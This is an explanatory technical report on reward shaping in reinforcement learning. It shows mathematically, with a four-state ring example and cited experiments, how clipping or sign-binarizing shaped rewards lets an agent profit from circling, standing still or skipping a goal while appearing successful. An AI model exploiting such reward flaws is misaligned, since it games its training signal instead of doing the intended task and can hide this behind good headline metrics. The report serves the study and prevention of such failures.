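# How Clipping a Shaped Reward Lets an Agent Profit from Going in Circles

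## Shaping rewards and why they cancel around a loop

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When a task's own reward comes too rarely to learn from, the designer adds a second, more frequent reward as guidance. The added reward can teach the wrong behavior, as it did in 1998, when a program controlling a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles. Potential-based shaping avoids this by subtracting on the way back whatever reward it added on the way out, so that a round trip earns nothing. This cancellation depends on adding up the rewards unaltered. Many training systems alter them first, for instance by cutting every large reward down to a fixed limit, and a round trip can then earn reward.

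### Rewards, returns and the trouble with rare rewards

At each step the agent (the program in training) is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, arrives in a next state $s'$ and receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the state. The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

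The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means no discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The base reward $r$ is the reward that defines the task, before anything is added to it.

Base rewards are often sparse. In LavaCrossing, a small navigation task, the agent must cross a nine-by-nine grid through the single opening in a line of lava. It receives between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on its speed, and nothing otherwise. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on this reward alone and found that in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time, the agent had never crossed the lava line. An agent that has not found the opening gets zero whether it came close or wandered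 aimlessly.

Shaping supplies the missing signal. When the same researchers added a shaping reward based on the shortest path to the goal, the average final success rate over ten runs rose from 0.76 to 0.93. The gain over all of training was borderline significant with the agent's standard field of view (p = 0.0499) and more clearly significant with a narrower one (p = 0.007). Shaping did not help on an easier map without lava, where unshaped agents already did well.

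### The potential and its difference

Ng, Harada and Russell set out the potential-based form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, usually higher the closer the state is to success. The shaping reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

and the agent trains on the combined reward $r + F$.

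Klassen (2016) shows why the subtraction matters with a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. Four states stand in a row before a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right and a step back together earn $(-1+3) + (-1) = 1$, so an agent can collect more than the goal's reward by repeating the pair enough times. If the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the step right still gains 3, but the step back loses 3. The pair then earns −2, the same as in the original task.

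The same thing happens on any path, however long. Take a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the shaping rewards with their discounts:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr)$$

Multiply out, and split the sum in two:

$$= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$$

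Write both sums out term by term:

$$= \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_2) + \dots + \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)\bigr] - \bigl[\Phi(s_0) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_1) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\,\Phi(s_{T-1})\bigr]$$

Every term from $\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$ to $\gamma^{T-1}\,\Phi(s_{T-1})$ occurs once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the two ends survive:

$$= \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The states in between cancel out of the shaping total, so it depends only on where the path starts, where it ends and how long it is. The rest of the argument relies on this cancellation, which is called telescoping.

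### What one lap earns

A loop of $L$ steps ends where it began, so $s_L = s_0$ and the total shaping reward for one lap is

$$(\gamma^L - 1)\,\Phi(s_0).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is exactly zero for every loop. With $\gamma < 1$ it is zero only if the starting state happens to have potential zero. "Loops earn nothing" is therefore a slight simplification, and some numbers help. Take three states A, B and C with potentials 1, 3 and 5, a discount factor of 0.9, and the loop A → B → C → A:

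| Step | Shaping reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| B → C | 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| C → A | 0.9 × 1 − 5 = −4.1 | 0.81 | −3.321 |
| One lap | | | −0.271 |

The formula gives the same result, $(0.9^3 - 1) \times 1 = -0.271$. Two of the three steps give positive rewards, and the third gives a penalty slightly larger than their sum. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) emphasizes that single steps in a loop can give large shaping rewards, because people sometimes claim that a loop generates none at all. The guarantee covers only the discounted sum of those rewards.

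The leftover is harmless even when it is positive, which happens when potentials are negative (a common choice is minus the distance to the goal). If the agent runs forever and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero, so the shaping total from $s_0$, including the leftover from any laps, is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy. In the example, that total is −1. One lap contributes −0.271, and the future from A onwards, discounted by $0.9^3$, contributes the remaining −0.729.

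All this holds only if the discount in the sum is the same $\gamma$ as in $F$. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into two parts to show what happens otherwise:

$$F(s,s') = \bigl[\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] - (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed term measures progress, and its undiscounted sum around a loop is zero. The second term is small but present at every step. In the paper's task, the starting state has potential −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so an agent that turns on the spot at the start collects 0.01 per step. Over the 324 steps of an episode, this adds up to 3.24 without discounting, while the base reward never exceeds 1. The advantage disappears in the discounted return, which the agent is supposed to maximise.

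### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell turned the cancellation into a theorem about optimal policies. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces the statement in full. Fix the states, the actions and the discount factor, and let $F$ be any function of a state, an action and a next state. Call $F$ potential-based if some $\Phi$ exists with $F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ throughout. (With $\gamma = 1$ the condition leaves out steps starting from the absorbing state, the one in which an undiscounted task must eventually end.) Then:

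- Sufficiency: if $F$ is potential-based, every optimal policy for the combined reward $r + F$ is also optimal for the base reward $r$. The converse holds as well, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies.
- Necessity: if $F$ is not potential-based, there exist transition probabilities and a base reward for which no optimal policy under $r + F$ is optimal under $r$.

Sufficiency follows in one line from the Bellman equation, the recursive rule that optimal values obey. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

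$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) states the result for any bounded $\Phi$. A badly chosen potential may slow the agent's learning, but it cannot change which policy is best. The same shift applies to the value of any fixed policy (Klassen's slides), so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

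The necessity result is easier to overstate. It means that a shaping reward without a potential will change the optimal policies in some environment, but such a reward may do no harm in the one at hand. As Bahrpeyma accurately puts it, no form other than potential-based shaping is safe for *all* transition dynamics. Knowing a little about the environment does not necessarily give a designer more options. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) considers a designer who knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If different actions can lead to a state's different successors, potential-based shaping is still the only additive kind that always preserves the optimal policies.

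Loops explain much of the necessity claim. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from the requirement that, without discounting, shaping rewards sum to zero around every cycle. If the agent can also get from any state to any other, we can pick a reference state and define $\Phi(s)$ as the total shaping reward along any route from there to $s$. The route doesn't matter, because adding the same return path to any two routes makes two loops that each total zero, so the routes must have equal totals. $\Phi$ is therefore well defined, and $F$ is the change in $\Phi$ from one state to the next. Without discounting, then, shaping rewards sum to zero around every loop exactly when they come from a potential.

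### When episodes end

Most practical tasks end, either at a goal or when time runs out. The leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then does not shrink to zero, and it depends on where the agent chose to finish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second. Suppose the first has potential 1,000, the second 10, and the state before them 0. The combined rewards are then $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first state, which is worse, for every $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

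Grześ's remedy is to set $\Phi(s_T) = 0$ at whatever state ends the episode. The shaping total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ on every path, because the last step cancels whatever the agent gained by moving to states of higher potential. Grześ had earlier proposed zeroing the shaping reward of the last step, but that does not work because the same imbalance can arise one state before. Bahrpeyma credits the zero-potential rule to Grześ, though writers often treat it as part of the 1999 theorem. According to Grześ, the original left shaping rewards undefined in goal states and did not consider what potential those states should have. Klassen's slides do list a zero potential at the absorbing state as a condition for the undiscounted value formulas. The unsettled case was an episode that could end in any of several states.

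The rule also shows that the theorem places little constraint on single steps. With negative potentials, a step into any final state earns a positive shaping reward, and in LavaCrossing the lava is a final state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that, under a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal gets about +0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about +0.12 for a step towards the goal. Stepping into lava is still never optimal, since both endings have the same shaping total and only the goal adds base reward. But a learner responds to individual rewards long before it has a good estimate of their sum. Early in training, 53.3% of episodes ended in lava with this shaping, compared with 22.5% without it. The comparison was exploratory, but the researchers had predicted its direction from the arithmetic.

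### Why practitioners bound rewards

The size of individual rewards is a separate practical problem. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the return still to come from each state. At each step they compare the critic's estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and they adjust the network in proportion to the error. A reward of 1,000 among rewards of about 1 produces an error roughly a thousand times larger, and under a squared loss a few such steps can dominate training. The remedy is to bound the rewards, most commonly by clipping, which replaces any reward above a limit $c$ with $c$ and any reward below $-c$ with $-c$. Bounded rewards also let one learning rate (the size of each adjustment) work for tasks with very different reward scales, which is one reason researchers have long clipped scores in Atari games.

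In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained simulated machines to reach a target posture and hold it, with a penalty on squared speed. At a penalty weight of 1, training failed. A two-link pendulum stayed on target for 0.018 seconds at best, and a seven-joint robot arm for 0.008. Capping the squared speed at 4 before applying the penalty raised these times to 5.72 and 9.46 seconds, and reduced the critic's mean squared error on the pendulum from about 26 million to about 1,000. These figures come from a single random seed, though sweeps over five seeds showed the same recovery.

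So a cap can rescue training, and the critic's error suggests how. The experiment is weaker evidence for clipping in general, because the cap applied only to the speed penalty, not the whole reward, and the tasks involved no potential-based shaping. Removing the penalty worked even better, at 6.87 and 14.58 seconds, so the cap was reducing the harm from an unnecessary term.

A designer who uses shaping and also wants bounded rewards may want to apply the limit last, to the combined reward $r + F$. This is a per-step transform, a function applied to each step's reward separately before summing. Its output still equals the base reward plus an extra term, but that term need not have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and when it doesn't, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. The shaping terms cancel across steps. In the three-state loop above, the potential of C adds $0.9 \times 5$ to the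 reward for arriving at C and subtracts $5$ from the reward for leaving it, and these amounts cancel only in the discounted sum. Changing each step's reward before that sum can therefore prevent the cancellation.

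## How clipping the summed reward makes a loop pay

Clipping limits large gains and large losses equally, but a loop can have one without the other. If the potential rises in several small steps and falls in one large step, clipping reduces the loss but none of the gains. A ring of four states shows this effect in round numbers. The ring and the derivations based on it are original to this report.

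### A ring of four states

States A, B, C and D have potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3. The agent must go from A to B to C to D. At D it can either step back to A and start another lap or enter the goal, which ends the episode. Each step around the ring has a base reward of −0.1, a small penalty for taking time. Entering the goal has a base reward of +10, and the goal has potential 0, following Grześ's rule for final states. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$). An undiscounted task must end whatever the agent does (see Klassen's slides), so the episode also stops after 100 steps.

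| Step | Base reward | Shaping reward | Combined reward | Clipped at ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | −0.1 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B → C | −0.1 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C → D | −0.1 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D → A | −0.1 | −3 | −3.1 | −1 |
| **One lap** | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | **+1.7** |
| D → goal | +10 | −3 | 7 | 1 |

The lap return is the total reward from going once around the loop. Before clipping, it is −0.4, the sum of the four step penalties, because the shaping rewards cancel. After clipping, it is +1.7. This makes the loop a paying loop, meaning one whose lap return is zero or negative before a per-step transform and positive after it.

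An agent that does $n$ laps and then enters the goal has an unclipped return of $9.7 - 0.4n$, so it should go straight to the goal. With clipping, the return becomes $3.7 + 1.7n$, and the agent should do as many laps as it can. In 100 steps, it can do 24 laps and then take the four steps to the goal. This earns 44.5 in clipped reward, compared with 3.7 for going directly, but 0.1 in base reward, compared with 9.7.

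This agent still reaches the goal in every episode, but on the last possible step, so someone who tracked only its perfect success rate would miss the circling. The agent must be able to observe how much time is left to do this. Otherwise, it may circle until the episode stops, for a clipped return of 42.5.

The 1998 bicycle experiment had a cruder version of the same problem. In a passage quoted in Klassen's slides, the experimenters explain that their agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for heading the other way, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent on the ring is penalised for going back, but by 1 instead of the 3.1 needed for cancellation.

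### Losses cut off and gains cut off

We can say exactly how much clipping adds to a lap. For a limit $c$ and a single combined reward $x$, clipping amounts to two corrections:

$$\mathrm{clip}(x) = x + \max(0,\, -c - x) - \max(0,\, x - c).$$

At most one of them is ever above zero. The first is the part of a loss that lies beyond the limit, and the second is the part of a gain that lies beyond it. Now add up the equation over the $L$ steps of a loop, with combined rewards $x_0, \dots, x_{L-1}$ and the usual discounts:

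$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t\,\mathrm{clip}(x_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t x_t + \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t \max(0, -c - x_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t \max(0, x_t - c).$$

In words:

$$\text{clipped lap return} = \text{unclipped lap return} + \text{losses cut off} - \text{gains cut off}.$$

On the ring, the reward for the step from D to A is 2.1 below the lower limit, and no step's reward is above the upper limit. The identity gives $-0.4 + 2.1 - 0 = 1.7$, which matches the table.

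Without discounting, the unclipped return from a lap is just its base reward. If a lap loses base reward, the agent profits from looping exactly when the losses removed by clipping exceed the gains removed by more than that amount. On the ring, clipping removes 2.1 more in losses than in gains, while a lap loses 0.4 in base reward.

When the limit $c$ is between 0.9 and 3.1, clipping affects only the fall, and the lap return is $2.7 - c$. Below 0.9, clipping also reduces each of the three gains to $c$, so the lap return is $3c - c = 2c$.

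| Limit $c$ | Lap return | Reward for entering the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3.1 | −0.4 | 3.1 |

The agent gains reward from each lap at any clipping limit below 2.7. Lowering the limit below 0.9 reduces the reward for a lap, but it reduces the reward for the step into the goal in the same proportion, so a lap still earns twice as much as that step.

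### Which loops pay

Suppose the potential rises in $m$ equal steps of size $h$ and then falls all the way back in one step, with a cost $k$ on every step. If the rises stay within the limit and the fall goes beyond it, the clipped lap return is

$$m(h - k) - c.$$

With clipping, the fall gives a reward of $-c$ however high the agent has climbed. With $h = 1$, $k = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, a lap with a three-step climb totals 1.7, as in the ring, and a lap with a ten-step climb totals 8. Without clipping, the totals would be −0.4 and −1.1, so the longer lap would be worse.

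Potentials have this shape wherever progress takes many steps to build but can be lost through one mistake. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train language models on tasks such as web shopping, using a potential that measures how many task requirements the agent has validly met. In one example, an agent shopping for lotion puts body wash in its basket. This step breaks the product-type requirement and reduces the credit for size and scent, which depend on the product type. A potential based on distance in a maze is less vulnerable to such loops, because one step away from the goal undoes about as much progress as one step towards it makes.

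The effect of clipping also depends on the direction of travel. If the agent could travel the ring backwards, from A to D to C to B to A, the combined rewards would be 2.9, −1.1, −1.1 and −1.1. They still sum to −0.4, but clipping turns them into 1, −1, −1 and −1, which sum to −2, five times the unclipped loss. Clipping cuts 1.9 off the one large gain and only 0.1 off each of the three losses, so the total becomes $-0.4 + 0.3 - 1.9 = -2$.

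Clipping can distort a choice between two routes even when neither contains a loop. Suppose the ring also has a shortcut, a single step from A to D with the same penalty of 0.1. Before clipping, the shortcut earns 2.9 and the route through B and C earns 2.7, because the longer route incurs two more step penalties. After clipping, the shortcut earns only 1, but the longer route still earns 2.7 because its reward is spread over steps too small to be clipped.

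An agent gains little from a loop whose potential rises and falls in equal steps. Suppose it moves between two states with potentials 0 and 5, again with a step penalty of 0.1. The combined rewards are 4.9 and −5.1, which clipping turns into 1 and −1. Without discounting, these sum to zero, so clipping removes the lap's 0.2 penalty but doesn't make the loop profitable. With $\gamma$ below 1, an agent that starts from the lower state and circles forever receives $1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \dots = 1/(1+\gamma)$ in total, which is about half of one clipped reward at $\gamma = 0.99$.

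### Steps that discounting pushes over the limit

With discounting, the shaping reward depends on the level of the potential as well as on how much it changes at each step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that adding a constant $b$ to the potential of every non-final state changes the shaping reward of every step between non-final states by $-(1-\gamma)b$. Without clipping, this doesn't affect the choice between episodes that reach a final state, because their shaping totals all change by the same amount. With clipping, it can push the rewards for some steps over the limit and leave others below it.

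A common potential has this problem. Let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps to the goal, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a clipping limit of 1, no step cost and a reward of +10 for reaching the goal. At distance $d$, standing still earns a shaping reward of $0.01d$, and a step towards the goal earns $0.99 + 0.01d$. For any distance between 2 and 100, clipping reduces the reward for the forward step to 1 and leaves the reward for standing still unchanged.

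From 50 steps away, standing still forever earns a discounted return of $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. Walking to the goal earns 1 on each of 50 steps, for a discounted return of 39.5. This includes the last step, where the clipping limit removes nearly all of the goal's reward. An agent that maximises the clipped return therefore stands still, even though clipping has cut off no losses. Without clipping, the discounted shaping rewards would total 50 in both cases, and the goal's base reward would determine which was better. Clipping reduces the shaping total only for the agent that walks.

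### Base rewards that vanish

Clipping applies to the combined reward, so a large shaping reward can hide the base reward on the same step. Suppose a designer notices the circling and adds a base penalty of 5 to the step from D to A, because only an agent starting another lap takes that step. The penalty lowers the combined reward there from −3.1 to −8.1, but clipping turns both into −1. The unclipped return for a lap drops to −5.4, while the clipped return stays at +1.7. Any base reward up to +2 on that step gives the same clipped result, so the designer could even reward the agent for going back without changing what it learns from.

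The penalty would affect the clipped reward on a climbing step, where the combined reward is still within the limit. A penalty of 1.8 on the step from C to D lowers the clipped return of a lap to −0.1, so the agent does best to enter the goal on its first visit to D. But every successful agent also has to take that step, so the designer would be penalizing the correct route to discourage the loop.

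Clipping also reduces the reward for reaching the goal. The step into the goal has a combined reward of 7, which is clipped to 1. Raising the goal's base reward from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing, because the combined reward of 997 is also clipped to 1. Only the time limit caps the number of laps, so with enough time the laps earn more than the goal, however large its base reward.

A small goal reward makes the problem worse. Many sparse tasks give 1 for success, and on the ring the combined reward for reaching the goal would then be $1 - 3 = -2$, which clipping turns into −1. The step from D back to A also earns −1. At D, the agent therefore gets the same penalty for finishing the task as for losing all its progress, but only returning to A leads to another three gains of 0.9. Success produces a loss on that step because the potential at the goal is zero. This does no harm in the unclipped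 sum, where the loss cancels the 3 that the agent gained on the way up.

### When clipping leaves loops alone

If no step on any loop has a combined reward larger than $c$ in absolute value, clipping cuts off no losses or gains on those steps, and the cancellation there is exact with or without discounting. On the ring, this requires $c$ to be at least 3.1. A designer can ensure the condition holds without listing the loops. It is enough for the largest absolute base reward and the largest absolute shaping reward, over steps that don't end the episode, to add up to no more than $c$.

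The shortest-path potential in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's LavaCrossing experiments would pass this test with a limit of 1. It is minus the remaining distance divided by the starting distance, which is at least 12 steps, so one ordinary step changes it by at most about 0.08. Discounting adds roughly 0.01 to the shaping reward, and the base reward is zero until the goal. Clipping at ±1 would therefore have left every loop in that task unchanged and only slightly reduced the reward for the final step of the quickest successes. The potential that made standing still attractive, which is minus the number of steps remaining, differs from this one only in scale.

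The potential used by Chen and colleagues always lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot change by more than 1, and clipping the changes at ±1 has no effect. The undiscounted shaping rewards then telescope, so they sum to zero around a loop. Chen and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 for most of their runs, and they do not claim that the optimal policies stay the same in those runs. They clip the shaping reward alone, before adding any base reward, but the same identity applies with $F$ in place of $r + F$.

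Even when the limit is safe for loops, clipping can distort other rewards. With a limit of 3.1 on the ring, the agent loses 0.4 on an extra lap, as it should, but clipping cuts the reward for stepping into the goal from 7 to 3.1. If D also led to a second goal worth 20, both goals would earn 3.1, and the clipped reward would give the agent no reason to prefer the better one.

### Why the theorem of 1999 does not settle the matter

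There seems to be a shortcut through all this arithmetic. Any clipped reward is the base reward plus some extra term,

$$E = \mathrm{clip}(r + F) - r.$$

On the ring, $E$ is 1, 1, 1 and −0.9, which sums to 2.1 over a lap. Without discounting, shaping rewards that come from a potential sum to zero around every loop, so $E$ does not come from a potential. By the 1999 theorem, only potential-based shaping is certain to preserve the optimal policies, so clipping may change them but does not have to.

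The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem guarantees only that some task goes wrong, which may not be the one at hand. Clipping adds another problem, because the theorem holds the shaping reward fixed while the task varies. *Calculus on MDPs* makes this order explicit in its definition of an optimality-preserving reward, where the designer picks $F$ and the optimal policies must then stay the same for every base reward and every environment that fits the known transitions. With clipping, $E$ depends on $r$, so we can't hold $E$ fixed while varying the base reward.

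The extra terms that clipping produces depend on the ring's step cost. At a step cost of 1, they are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If we add those same four numbers to a ring with a step cost of 0.7, a lap earns $-2.8 + 3 = +0.2$, and the optimal policy changes. The theorem guarantees a counterexample of this kind, but clipping would never produce this one, because at a step cost of 0.7 the extra terms are 1, 1, 1 and −0.3, and a lap earns −0.1. The counterexample is a real task with a real shaping reward, but we can't use it to draw conclusions about a clipped reward.

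The ring with a step cost of 0.7 is also a counterexample to the conclusion itself. Its extra terms sum to 2.7 around the loop, so they cannot come from a potential. But entering the goal from D earns 1, while doing one more lap first earns 0.9 in total, so the agent should still go straight to the goal, as in the base task. The clipped return of a lap is $2 - 3k$ for any step cost $k$ up to 2, so a lap increases the agent's return only when $k$ is below two thirds.

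For a fixed task, more changes to the reward leave the optimal policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of these changes for each task, which includes more than potential-based shaping. Whether a clipped reward stays within that set depends on the task's numerical values.

The identity does yield a weaker general result for clipping. Suppose that in an undiscounted task with zero base reward, some potential and clipping limit cut off more in losses than in gains around a loop. The clipped return for a lap is then positive, and because it changes continuously with the base reward, it stays positive under a small enough penalty on each step. Each lap now has a negative return in the base task but a positive return after clipping, so given enough time the optimal policies differ. For any such potential,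 there is therefore some base reward for which clipping changes the optimal policy. Checking whether a particular task's base reward is one of these requires adding up its clipped lap returns, as in the table for the ring.

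## Sign rewards, squashed rewards and one-sided cuts

Besides clipping, designers bound rewards by passing them through smooth curves, keeping only their signs, or replacing the negative ones with zero. All of these transform each step's reward separately. For an arbitrary potential, the only bounded per-step transform that keeps the total reward around every loop at zero is the useless one that turns every reward into zero.

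### Only rescaling preserves the cancellation

*Calculus on MDPs* treats potential-based shaping as the gradient of a potential, by analogy with physics, where a force derived from a potential does no net work around a closed path. In those terms, we want to know which functions, applied separately to each step's shaping reward, always turn one gradient into another.

Let $g$ be the transform, and consider a task with no base reward and no discounting. The combined reward for a step is then the change in potential, and these changes sum to zero around a loop. For $g$ to preserve this cancellation, the transformed changes must also sum to zero for every loop and every potential.

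Going back and forth between two states with potentials 0 and $x$ involves one gain and one loss of the same size, so

$$g(x) + g(-x) = 0.$$

This makes $g$ an odd function, one for which $g(-x) = -g(x)$. A loop through three states with potentials 0, $x$ and $x + y$ gives

$$g(x) + g(y) + g(-(x+y)) = 0,$$

and since $g$ is odd, we can move the last term to the other side:

$$g(x+y) = g(x) + g(y).$$

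So $g$ must be additive. Let $k = g(1)$. Adding up $n$ ones gives $g(n) = nk$, and splitting 1 into $n$ equal parts gives $g(1/n) = k/n$, so $g(q) = kq$ for every fraction $q$. If a larger reward never becomes smaller than a lesser one, then $g$ at any other number lies between its values at the fractions just below and just above. That leaves only $g(x) = kx$, which is multiplication by a constant. (Other additive functions exist, but their graphs come arbitrarily close to every point in the plane, so nobody would use one on rewards.)

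Multiplying by a positive constant is also safe with base rewards and discounting, because it scales every return by the same factor. But it can't limit large rewards without shrinking small ones in the same proportion. An additive $g$ can't have a fixed bound, since $g(nx) = n\,g(x)$ grows without limit as $n$ increases unless $g(x)$ is zero.

Adding a constant to every reward also fails the test, because an agent that stands still then earns the constant at every step. This is harmless in a discounted task that never ends, because every policy gains the same total. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that adding a constant can change the optimal policy in a task that ends.

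### Broken cancellation without a paying loop

A nonlinear transform doesn't always create a profitable loop. Suppose the designer caps gains at $c$ but leaves losses unchanged, so that $g(x) = \min(x, c)$. The shaping rewards no longer cancel over a lap, but the cap never raises the reward for a step, so it can't raise the return for a lap. On the ring of four states with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, with no base reward and a cap of 0.5, a lap earns $3 \times 0.5 - 3 = -1.5$.

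Such a cap can still make an agent avoid the goal. If the goal is worth 1 on this ring, an agent that climbs from A to D and enters the goal should earn $3 + (1 - 3) = 1$. With the cap, it earns $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, so it does better to stay at A if waiting there earns 0.

Any transform that bounds losses and still rewards some gain will give some loop a positive total reward, whatever the shape of its curve. Suppose the transform never turns a loss into anything worse than $-c$, and gives a positive reward $g(x)$ for some gain $x$. If the potential rises by $x$ on each of $n$ steps and then falls by $nx$ in one, a lap earns at least $n\,g(x) - c$, which is positive once $n$ is large enough. The transforms in use differ in which loops have a positive total reward, and in whether a designer can avoid such loops by rescaling the potential.

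### Keeping only the sign

Sign-binarizing goes back to early work on Atari games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the same type of network on seven games whose scores differed greatly in scale. During training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They acknowledged that this might hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Game scores change by whole numbers, so clipping at ±1 would have given the same result. The two transforms differ for fractional rewards, which are common in shaping.

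If each reward is replaced by its sign, with zero base reward and no discounting, the return from a lap is the number of steps on which the potential rises minus the number on which it falls. The ring has three rises and one fall, so a lap earns +2. A ring with ten rises and one fall would earn +9.

A step cost is less effective at discouraging loops when the agent receives only the sign of the reward than when the reward is clipped. With a cost of 0.9 per step, each of the three rises on the ring still has a combined reward of +0.1, which becomes +1. The fall becomes −1, so a lap still earns +2, even though it loses 3.6 in base reward. Clipping at ±1 leaves the three gains at 0.1 and turns the fall into −1, so a lap returns −0.7.

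Shrinking the potential does not fix sign rewards either. It makes clipping harmless on loops once every step is within the limit, but a gain of 0.001 has the same sign as a gain of 1,000. If each step carries a penalty, the designer can shrink the potential until the penalty outweighs every gain, and the agent no longer profits from the loop. However, the signs are then those of the base reward alone, so the shaping no longer affects the reward the agent receives.

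Taking signs preserves the cancellation when every change in potential is either zero or the same size $h$, because it then only divides each change by $h$. In a grid, the negative of the number of steps to the goal is such a potential, because one move changes it by at most 1. Combining signs with shortest-path shaping is therefore safe if there is no discounting and no base reward along the way.

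### Paid for standing still

Discounting breaks this special case. With $\Phi$ equal to minus the distance $d$ to the goal, standing still earns $(1-\gamma)\,d$, the small reward that already made waiting worthwhile under clipping. Keeping only the sign turns this reward into +1 at every distance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, standing still forever is then worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, while walking to the goal from 50 steps away is worth 39.5, as it was under clipping, and entering the goal from the last square earns 1. The agent now earns as much by stopping on the last square as anywhere else, whereas under clipping the reward for standing still shrank as the agent approached the goal.

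In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's LavaCrossing task, an agent that turns on the spot until time runs out earns an undiscounted return of 3.24. If each reward were replaced by its sign, that return would be 324, while a 20-step walk to the goal could earn at most 20.

The effect also reaches steps that lead the wrong way. A step from distance $d$ to $d + 1$ earns $(1-\gamma)d - \gamma$, which is positive beyond 99 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. From there, the agent gets +1 whether it advances, waits or retreats. Müller and Kudenko give the general condition, which is that with a negative potential a decrease smaller than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}|\Phi(s)|$ earns a positive shaping reward. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its derivation leads to this form.)

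Positive potentials have the opposite problem. Müller and Kudenko show that progress smaller than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$ earns a negative shaping reward. At a potential of 150, a step that raises the potential by 1 earns $0.99 \times 151 - 150 = -0.51$, standing still earns −1.5, and a step that lowers the potential by 1 earns −2.49. These rewards are in the right order, but they all have sign −1. A step into a final state, where the potential must be zero, earns −150 plus the base reward, so the sign is −1 for both a goal worth 10 and a trap. The best an agent that learns from the signs can do is then to end the episode as soon as possible, in the trap if that is closer.

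A step cost can fix the standing-still case. If the agent is never more than 50 steps from the goal, waiting earns between 0.01 and 0.5 in shaping reward, and a step forward earns at least 1. A cost of 0.6 per step makes the reward for waiting negative and keeps the reward for moving forward positive, so the signs are right again. The cost has to exceed $(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distance, so a cost of 0.1 would deter waiting only within 10 steps of the goal.

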